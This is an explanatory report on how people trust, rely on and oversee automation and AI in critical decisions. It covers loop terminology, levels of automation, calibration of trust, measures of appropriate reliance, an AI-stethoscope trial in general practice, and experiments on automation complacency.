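# Trust in AI and Human Reliance on It in Critical Decisions: When People Should Keep Control

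## Trust, reliance and human control: the background

Researchers in engineering psychology, computer science and law study how far people trust and use AI in critical decisions, and when people should keep control of those decisions. The AI may gather evidence, give advice or act, in settings where a mistake does serious harm. Much of the early evidence comes from cockpits, ships and industrial plants, and the same questions now arise in hospitals, armed forces and software companies.

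A physician examines a breathless patient with a digital stethoscope. A microphone in the chest piece records the heart, and software filters out background noise, analyses the recording, and either warns of a probable murmur (the sound of turbulent blood flow, often from a damaged valve) or shows nothing unusual. The physician also listens, looks at the patient, and decides whether to order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The physician may then treat the patient, and listens again at the next visit.

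This is a critical loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in which a wrong decision can cause serious harm. A valve defect the physician misses may go untreated until the heart fails. A needless scan does less damage, but it worries the patient and makes someone else wait. The repetition matters as much as the stakes, because a physician who has seen the software perform well for months will expect things of it with the next patient that a newcomer would not.

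### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act without that person's approval. For example, a physician is in the loop if the software can propose a scan but only a physician can order one. If the software books scans by itself while the physician watches the bookings and can cancel them, the physician is on the loop. If the software books scans and nobody is involved at the time, people are out of the loop.

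Much of the argument over these terms concerns weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reserved "human-in-the-loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control of military AI in *The End of the Loop* and uses "on the loop" to mean human oversight of an otherwise automated process. Civilian policy has adopted the terms. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both arrangements as means of oversight and add "human-in-command", in which people decide whether and when to use a system.

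The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" reveal less about human control than they appear to. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that many people who speak of a human in the loop never specify which loop they mean. A physician who approves every scan is in the loop that ends in a scan, but not in the faster loop in which the software decides, many times a second, which sounds are noise. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* notes that when decisions come fast enough, a person on the loop who is entitled to intervene often has no time to do so.

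### What a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a more exact description in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over all or part of each stage. The stethoscope's microphone and noise filter belong to the first stage, and the murmur warning belongs to the second. Software that recommended a scan would belong to the third, and software that booked one would belong to the fourth.

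The question of how much the machine does at a given stage is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and proposed a ten-level scale that engineers still use. The scale lines up with the loop terms roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Where this leaves the person |
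|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop, doing everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop, choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop, choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop, choosing and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop, approving |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
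| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still undo the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Out of the loop unless the person asks in time |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges this necessary | Out of the loop in most cases |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The scale describes the choosing and acting stages well but the two earlier stages poorly. It also wrongly suggests that more automation always means less human control. A better noise filter in the stethoscope, for example, automates more and lets the physician hear more. Parasuraman and colleagues let the level differ from stage to stage, so a device can be highly automated in gathering information and barely automated in choosing. Separating the stages also helps locate errors. If the software issues a wrong warning, the physician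 can listen to the recording and disagree. But if the filter has removed a faint murmur along with the noise, the physician cannot hear it, even though they are still in the loop and approve or refuse every scan.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that was written for workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Because trust requires this willingness to be vulnerable, predictability and cooperation are not enough. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee trusts that manager with bad news. An employee may also cooperate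 with a colleague only because a powerful superior would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

Mayer and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to machines. They meant it for a trustee whom the other party perceives as acting with volition, and they traced trust to the trustee's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Of these, only ability clearly applies to a tool such as a stethoscope. *Trust in Automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust more loosely, as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the same definition for AI teammates. Under both definitions, trust is a state of the person trusting, who has something to lose.

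Trustworthiness is how well the other party would actually do a task in a given context. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whom one may rightly trust to drive a car but wrongly trust to fly a plane. The paper defines trust as appropriate when it corresponds to actual trustworthiness. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust.

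Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, using a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this because the person is short of time or because setting the machine to work takes more effort than it saves.

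The stethoscope shows that trust, trustworthiness and reliance can vary separately. Suppose its software is accurate on adults in quiet rooms and poor on small children. A physician who has used it on adults for a year trusts it, with good reason. After moving to the children's ward, the physician trusts it as much as before, although it is much less trustworthy for the new task. One night an adult arrives in an emergency, and the physician would gladly use the device but has no time to fetch it, and so trusts it without relying on it. A colleague thinks the software is worthless but relies on it anyway, because a hospital rule requires a scan after every warning. Judging the two physicians' trust by their conduct that night would give the wrong answer for both. For the same reason, a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

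### Misuse and disuse

A hospital wants appropriate reliance from its physicians, which means they follow the software when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The two ways of failing are usually called misuse and disuse, terms that come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

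Lee and See collected cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

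Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse, which is easy to mistake for stubbornness, to false alarms. Designers cause these when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients have valve disease. The software correctly flags 18 of them but also flags one in ten healthy patients, so it gives 98 false warnings and 18 true ones. A physician who finds that about five in six warnings are false will start to ignore them, even though the software is good by ordinary standards.

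Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating functions without due regard for how this affects human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so when a crew or a physician relies wrongly on a machine, the error may result from a decision someone else made years earlier.

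### Trust in both directions

The phrase "AI in the critical loop" comes from a symposium at Stanford on 21–23 March 2022, *Putting AI in the Critical Loop*. It was one of nine that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held there that spring. The organisers used the phrase as a title and did not define it in their announcement. Nor did they file a formal report, according to Adler, Crandall and colleagues, who summarised the series, and the fullest record is the book that followed, *Putting AI in the Critical Loop* (2024), edited by Dasgupta, Llinas, Gillespie, Fouse, Lawless, Mittu and Sofge. (Stanford held an unrelated conference later in 2022 under the similar title "AI in the Loop: Humans in Charge".)

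The theme of both the symposium and the book is that people in a human-machine team need to trust the machine, and future machines may need to trust what people tell them to do. The organisers also wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers treat a system's safety as provisional when they finish the design and keep checking it while the system runs and adapts. The organisers regarded heavy human involvement largely as a drawback, because it limits the gains from autonomy and creates new problems of shared control.

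That departed from the usual meaning of trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of trust in military human-machine teams, uses the word for a human's confidence in the system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. Centeio Jorge and colleagues, in their chapter of the 2024 book, call this natural trust. They use "artificial trust" for the other direction, meaning the machine's estimate of how far it can trust a person with a task, as when a car assesses whether its driver is fit to keep driving. The term is easily misread as trust in artificial intelligence.

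### A safeguard that the machine changes

Organisations that adopt AI commonly keep a person in the loop to catch its mistakes. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) reported that Goldman Sachs uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive work, because the technology is probabilistic. The article also noted that this practice assumes people make better decisions than the machine, and that this assumption is not always true.

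A second, less discussed assumption is that the checker will behave as people did before the machine arrived. Parasuraman and colleagues rejected this in 2000, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A person beside a reliable machine tends to check it less, which researchers call complacency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation can also erode the skills a person needs when it fails. Trust also tends to reduce checking. Lee and See describe it as a substitute for supervision where direct observation is impractical, but the person in the loop is there to supervise. When the arrangement fails, the blame may still fall on that person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), an analysis of how such arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control and warns against using the human as a scapegoat.

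Suppose that software misses 10 of 100 patients with valve disease, and a physician working alone misses 20. If the physician acts on every warning and listens just as carefully when there is none, the physician should miss about 2 of the 10 patients the software missed. The pair then does far better than either alone. But suppose the physician listens less carefully when the software gives no warning, and so misses 8 of those 10. Suppose the physician is also tired of false alarms and dismisses 5 of the 90 correct warnings. The pair now misses 13 patients, 3 more than the software alone.

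## How trust in a machine turns into reliance on it

Physicians who stop listening carefully when the software gives no warning usually develop this habit over many patients. The chain from belief to trust to intention to action explains a single decision to rely on a machine. Lee and See explain the habit by turning this chain into a loop, because each act of reliance affects what the person learns about the machine next.

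### Around the loop

The loop between trust and reliance starts with what a person can find out about the machine. Lee and See sort this information into performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A physician might know that most of a digital stethoscope's warnings last month were false, that its software analyses the sound recording, and that its makers meant it for adults. People get some of this information second-hand. In an experiment Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

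People turn such information into trust partly by analysis, as when a physician weighs a device's hits and misses. They also reason by category, for example when they trust a device because they trust approved medical devices in general. And they react emotionally, for example with unease when the device does something unexpected. Lee and See think emotion influences analysis more than analysis influences emotion. People can also trust a system before they have used it. Operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose began with a high level of faith in it.

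Whether a person intends to rely on a machine depends on their trust in it, their workload, the risk they perceive, their self-confidence and the effort of using the machine. If they do rely on it and can see how it performs, they gain new information about it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much that trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time with adults in quiet rooms, 80% with adults on a noisy ward and 65% with small children, and a physician sees equal numbers of each. If the physician expects it to be right 80% of the time with everyone, that trust is well calibrated on average but has no resolution. The physician trusts the software too little with adults in quiet rooms and too much with children, where most of its errors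 occur.

Lee and See also distinguish trust by how specific it is. Trust with high functional specificity attaches to particular parts of a system, so a physician might trust the murmur warning but not the noise filter. Trust with high temporal specificity adjusts to recent changes in the system, such as damage to a microphone that morning. People's trust can be functionally specific. In the experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

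### How relying on a machine can hide its errors

People who distrust a machine tend not to use it, so they never see the good performance that would build trust, while people who trust it highly tend to check it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The strength of these effects depends on what the machine does. A physician who ignores a machine's heart murmur warnings still sees them and can notice when they turn out to be right. But an operator who runs a pump by hand gets no evidence of how well its automatic controller would perform. Lee and See suggest this is one reason operators' trust did not fully recover when an unreliable controller improved.

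Some errors are also easier to notice than others. The software in the earlier example flags 18 of the 20 patients with valve disease in a group of 1,000, along with 98 healthy ones. A physician who sends only the flagged patients for a scan finds out about all 98 false warnings, but learns nothing about the 2 missed patients, who are among the 884 not flagged, until they come back ill.

Suppose an update causes the software to miss 10 patients. The physician now gets 10 true warnings instead of 18, and nothing else looks different. Even a physician who re-examined one in ten of the unflagged patients would expect to find only one of the 10 who were missed. So people may lose trust in a machine over false alarms that did little harm, yet still trust it after misses that did great harm.

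*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning. A physician who reaches the same diagnosis as the software may therefore never notice that the software used reasoning that will fail with the next patient.

### How trust falls and recovers

When people do see errors, their trust changes with a delay. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation fits this well. In its simplest form, with trust *T* and the machine's observed capability *C* on the same scale,

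d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) / *τ*

where the time constant *τ* measures how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose the software's accuracy suddenly drops from 90% to 50%, the physician's trust stood at 90, and *τ* is ten working days. After ten days trust has fallen to about 65, and after thirty to about 52. The fall is fastest at the start, but for several weeks the physician trusts the software more than it deserves. The equation only works if the physician can observe *C*, which someone who never checks cannot do. In a 1994 experiment, an equation of this general type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation.

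People react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes, which the simple version leaves out. Lee and See found that a machine's worst behaviour has an outsized effect on trust, and that a machine that starts out unreliable earns less trust even after it improves. Predictability matters as much as the size of the error. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. These measurements come mostly from simulated plants and vehicles in the 1990s. In medicine, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that trust drops quickly after errors and is hard to restore fully, and that physicians and patients tolerate an AI's errors less than a human physician's.

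### Why equal trust can lead to different reliance

Two physicians who trust the software equally may still use it differently, and the best-studied reason is self-confidence. Operators tend to work by hand when they trust themselves more than the machine, and to use the machine when they trust it more. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can be badly calibrated too. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation set to match their own performance exactly. Self-confidence also changes with use, and physicians can lose it faster than they lose trust in the AI.

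Workload and time pressure can increase or decrease reliance. A physician with a full waiting room may accept the software's answer to save the minutes it would take to check, or may not use the device at all because it takes too long to set up.

People's sense of responsibility may also affect whether they hand over control. In one experiment, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. How people thought others saw them affected their willingness to hand over to the supposed human but not to the machine. The experimenters suggested that people may see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as entirely their own when the partner is a machine.

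Researchers disagree about how self-confidence and workload relate to trust. Lee and See treat them as separate influences on reliance, alongside trust. A later model by Hoff and Bashir, summarised in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024), treats them as causes of "situational trust". The model distinguishes situational trust from a person's general disposition to trust automation and from trust learned through experience. Keeping self-confidence and workload separate from trust makes it easier to explain why someone uses a machine they distrust.

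Either way, stated attitudes predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. Chu and colleagues had 22 physicians diagnose lung conditions with an AI that explained its answers in four formats. The format changed how much the physicians said they trusted the AI, but had no significant effect on accuracy. (Average accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable AI, so there was little room for an effect.)

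### Measuring reliance

Researchers therefore judge reliance by comparing the AI's advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer. Here is an invented set of 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer turns into correct final decisions, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The keep rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer leaves correct, here 76 out of 80, or 95%. A catch rate of 40% is not unusually low. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when the AI gave no explanation and in 37.7% when it gave one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

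A single accuracy figure shows neither the keep rate nor the catch rate. The reviewer in the table is right in 84 cases, but someone who forwarded every AI answer unread would be right in 80, with a keep rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate from copying the AI's answers the "AI floor" of a test question, and argue that testers should estimate it before using the question to judge people.

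The catch and keep rates have a blind spot of their own, because they do not show what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. A reviewer who approves a wrong diagnosis may have been talked out of the right one, or may never have known it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this difference important, especially ethically, so their method records an answer before the advice. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. Splitting the same 100 invented cases in this way gives:

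| Answer before advice | AI advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is how often the person ends up right when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. For this reviewer it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person stays right when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Deferring to the AI explains only part of the low catch rate. In 4 of the 12 uncaught errors the AI changed the reviewer's mind, but in the other 8 the reviewer had already made the same mistake independently. Warning this reviewer to be more sceptical might help with the 4, but catching the other 8 would take more skill or a different second opinion. The high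 keep rate also overstates how well the reviewer uses correct advice, because the reviewer already had the right answer in 60 of the 76 cases.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out the 68 cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgment. This is sensible in a study of how people handle disagreement, but for a hospital it removes the 8 cases in which both were wrong, which are the ones most likely to go unnoticed. The measures also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, whereas many workplaces show the case and the advice together. Asking for that first answer may itself change behaviour, because it makes people think before they see the advice.

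Researchers need both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

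Many experiments use simpler counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, here 88%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, here 20 out of 32, or about 63%. Neither distinguishes good switches from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that the field has not settled on a standard. If a person and an AI are both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, this counts as appropriate reliance under one scheme in the review and as "beneficial under-reliance" under another, while a third does not classify it.

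### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have also studied why people rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation": people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Both findings can hold if people start with high expectations of algorithms and then lose confidence in them after seeing them make errors. Lee and See's review supports this explanation, since it found that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they learn that it isn't.

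Sometimes the source of advice has little effect on whether people follow it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them under either label.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people's knowledge of AI determines whether they rely on it too much or too little. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot fall in between. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in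 which the aircraft was partly or fully hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

In most rounds, respondents then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told them the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They measured each respondent's background in AI with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience.

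The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered, with people who got every practice round wrong switching more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The description of the AI's testing had a substantial effect only on people who already trusted AI more than average.

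The curve fits the prediction, but it is weaker evidence about appropriate reliance than it appears. The switching rate includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25% to 16% could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn do report that, among people with low self-confidence, the share of switches that were correct rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest observed score was 0.86.

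A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study suggests that training can reduce this bias.

### Disuse in general practice

Disuse outside the laboratory may have little to do with distrust. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of a device much like the one in this report's running example. The device's software checks for signs of heart failure, irregular heart rhythm and valve disease. According to Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, the researchers assigned 96 British general practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to carry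 on as usual. Clinicians with the device could use it at their own discretion.

Over 12 months, the AI-enabled stethoscopes did not significantly increase the detection of heart failure. Practices that had them recorded 1,342 new cases among about 702,000 registered patients, while practices without them recorded 1,984 among about 851,000. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf attributes the lack of a significant increase mainly to many doctors not using the device consistently. Doctors performed nearly 13,000 examinations with it, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients.

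Patients whom doctors examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to be newly diagnosed with heart failure as those not examined with it. This suggests the device helped, but doctors chose whom to examine and probably picked patients whose hearts already worried them.

Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reported that 70% of the practices with the stethoscopes had stopped using them or used them infrequently by the end of the 12 months. The investigators blamed the extra steps the device added to appointments and its poor integration with patient records, which they said had limited its impact despite its accuracy. In Lee and See's terms, the effort of using the machine outweighed the trust in it. False alarms may have contributed, since two-thirds of the patients it flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it. Practices that stopped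 using the stethoscope could no longer learn how well it worked on their own patients.

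## Automation complacency: how attention leaves a reliable machine

The British practices that stopped using their AI stethoscopes relied on them too little. A practice that used one every day for a year might rely on it too much, because a device that is nearly always right gives its users little reason to keep checking it. People in aviation have long called this complacency. In 1976 the coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a collection of incident reports, defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that all is well.

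Nobody can observe self-satisfaction directly, so *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, defines complacency in a way researchers can test. A person is complacent when they are monitoring an automated system, check it less often than some standard requires, and this visibly affects their performance. Usually the person misses a failure, but a very late response also counts.

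Suppose a hospital expects its physicians to listen to every patient's heart even when the stethoscope's software shows nothing unusual. Under this definition, a physician who listens as often as expected but misses a faint murmur is not complacent, and neither is one who skips half the patients but happens to miss nothing. A physician who accepts a false warning makes a different mistake, called automation bias. The definition also depends on someone setting the right standard, and much of the dispute about complacency is over what that standard should be.

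### The founding experiment

The first direct evidence came from a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once: centre a drifting target with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervise software that monitored four engine gauges for malfunctions.

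When a pointer moved away from the centre of its gauge, the software normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each participant completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 malfunctions in each block.

For one group the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 (56%) for the rest. For the other group it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. (Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the lower level as 52%, which does not match 9 out of 16.)

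The two groups caught about the same share of the software's failures at first, but their detection rates clearly differed by about 20 minutes in, according to the fuller account in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants whose software had constant reliability caught an average of 33% of its failures, and those whose software varied in reliability caught 82%.

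Participants with the less reliable software ended up with fewer uncorrected malfunctions, because they caught a much larger share of those the software missed. In a typical block, the software with a constant 87.5% reliability left 2 malfunctions for the participant, who at a 33% catch rate would miss about 1.3 of them. The alternating software left 4.5 on average, but a participant who caught 82% of them would miss only about 0.8. This result later led researchers to try varying reliability as a remedy for complacency.

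For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut off the software. The participants who were used to constant reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but never as many as the others.

The experimenters had predicted the gap from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a view that people form when they first meet something and don't question afterward. People easily settle on such a view of a machine that behaves the same way every time. The experimenters were surprised, though, that the level of reliability seemed not to matter. Participants whose software missed 7 malfunctions in every block did no better at catching its failures than those whose software missed 2.

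### Where the attention went

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the gauges to watch. The participants caught nearly all the failures, whether the software's reliability was constant or varied. So they could read the gauges and recognise a malfunction when they looked. They often missed failures only when they also had to attend to the joystick and the pumps. This is the main reason Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention between competing tasks.

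The experimenters told all participants to focus on the joystick and the pumps because software would handle the gauges, though they also warned that the software was not completely reliable. Some of the low catch rate may therefore reflect participants following these instructions. But both groups received the same instructions, so this cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Performance on the other two tasks fits this account badly. If participants with constant software had moved their attention there from the gauges, they should have done those tasks better, but they did not. Perhaps extra attention does little for a task someone already does well enough, or perhaps participants did not direct it to anything useful.

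A later experiment supports the second possibility. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, had people direct simulated air traffic with or without software that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. Those with the software reported less workload and felt more disengaged, but they did no better on the tasks it left to them.

The 1993 experimenters had observed participants' eyes only informally, on video, and saw no systematic difference between the groups. In 2004 two researchers at the University of Toronto repeated the experiment with 24 new participants and an eye tracker that recorded each person's gaze 30 times a second. Participants whose software stayed highly reliable throughout again caught the fewest failures, and they left significantly longer gaps between looks at the gauges. Across all participants, those who left longer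 gaps tended to catch fewer failures (r = −0.57, about a third of the variance).

Other findings from Toronto don't fit easily with the idea that people are slowly lulled. The gaps in the constant, highly reliable group grew for the first 30 minutes and then shrank towards those of the other groups. These participants were the least confident in their ability to spot failures, which is the opposite of self-satisfaction. Average trust in the software did not differ significantly between groups, although the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference. But people who trusted the software more caught fewer failures.

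The Toronto researchers concluded that the eye movements and trust ratings seemed to contradict a diagnosis of complacency. That is true if complacency means a contented mood that deepens with time. Parasuraman and Manzey later defined complacency in three parts, and the data meet two of them, because participants were monitoring the software and longer gaps between looks went with missed failures. The third part requires a standard for how often participants should have looked, which the researchers did not work out.

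### One failure, a central display and a motorway

Software that fails several times every ten minutes is far less reliable than most machines people rely on. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore used the same simulation but had the software fail only once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were more likely to miss this failure than they were to miss engine malfunctions when they watched the gauges without software. They were also less likely to catch the failure if it happened in the last ten minutes rather than the first ten. People supervising only the gauges caught it equally well at either time.

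Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested whether participants missed failures because the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the joystick task in the middle. They moved the gauges to the centre, but participants whose automation had constant reliability still missed many failures, and those whose automation varied in reliability still did better. A designer cannot solve the problem just by putting the automated task where people are already looking. The result also suggests that people can have a gauge in view without taking in what it shows, which an eye tracker would not reveal.

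Drivers behaved similarly. De Waard and colleagues (1999) put 20 people in a simulated car that steered itself and kept its distance on an automated motorway. When the system failed to respond in an emergency, drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid coming dangerously close to the car in front, but only half did.

Not every experiment has found complacency. In Thackray and Touchstone (1989), *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, people monitored simulated air traffic for two hours. Some had a computer aid that warned of possible collisions but failed twice. Participants with the aid detected the conflicts it missed about as well as those without it. This result is consistent with the second half of the 1993 experiment, because the participants had no other task competing for their attention.

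Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Lack of pilot experience is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the volunteers in the flight simulations missed failures.

Machines can also affect where people look. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment in which 192 participants directed simulated air traffic. Simpler software highlighted aircraft that might conflict, and more advanced software dealt with the conflicts. When the advanced software failed but the highlighting still worked, having both could help people notice the failure. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to show them where to look.

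### Rare failures

Machines used for critical tasks fail much less often than the software in these simulations, and rarity makes failures harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. No machine was helping them, so rarity can reduce detection even without trust in automation.

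May and colleagues (1993) varied the reliability of automated monitoring software and found that people caught more of its failures when it failed more often. Even with the least reliable software, though, they caught fewer malfunctions than people who monitored by hand.

Whether people notice an automation failure also depends on the kind of failure. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people supervised several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they had more work. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives a person who is busy elsewhere no prompt to look.

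People are better at catching failures if they know when one is likely. Bowden and colleagues told participants how reliable the air traffic software would be, sometimes changing the description during the session, and had it fail only once. Participants were more likely to catch the failure if it came when they expected the software to be less reliable. They had not seen the software fail before, so the instructions alone produced this difference. In general practice, telling physicians that a stethoscope performs poorly on small children might have a similar effect, but only if its makers or the hospital know about the problem.

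### How often a person should check

A missed failure does not prove that the person was checking too little. As Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and complacency* (2000), even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some events. Before calling a person complacent, researchers must work out how often that person should have looked.

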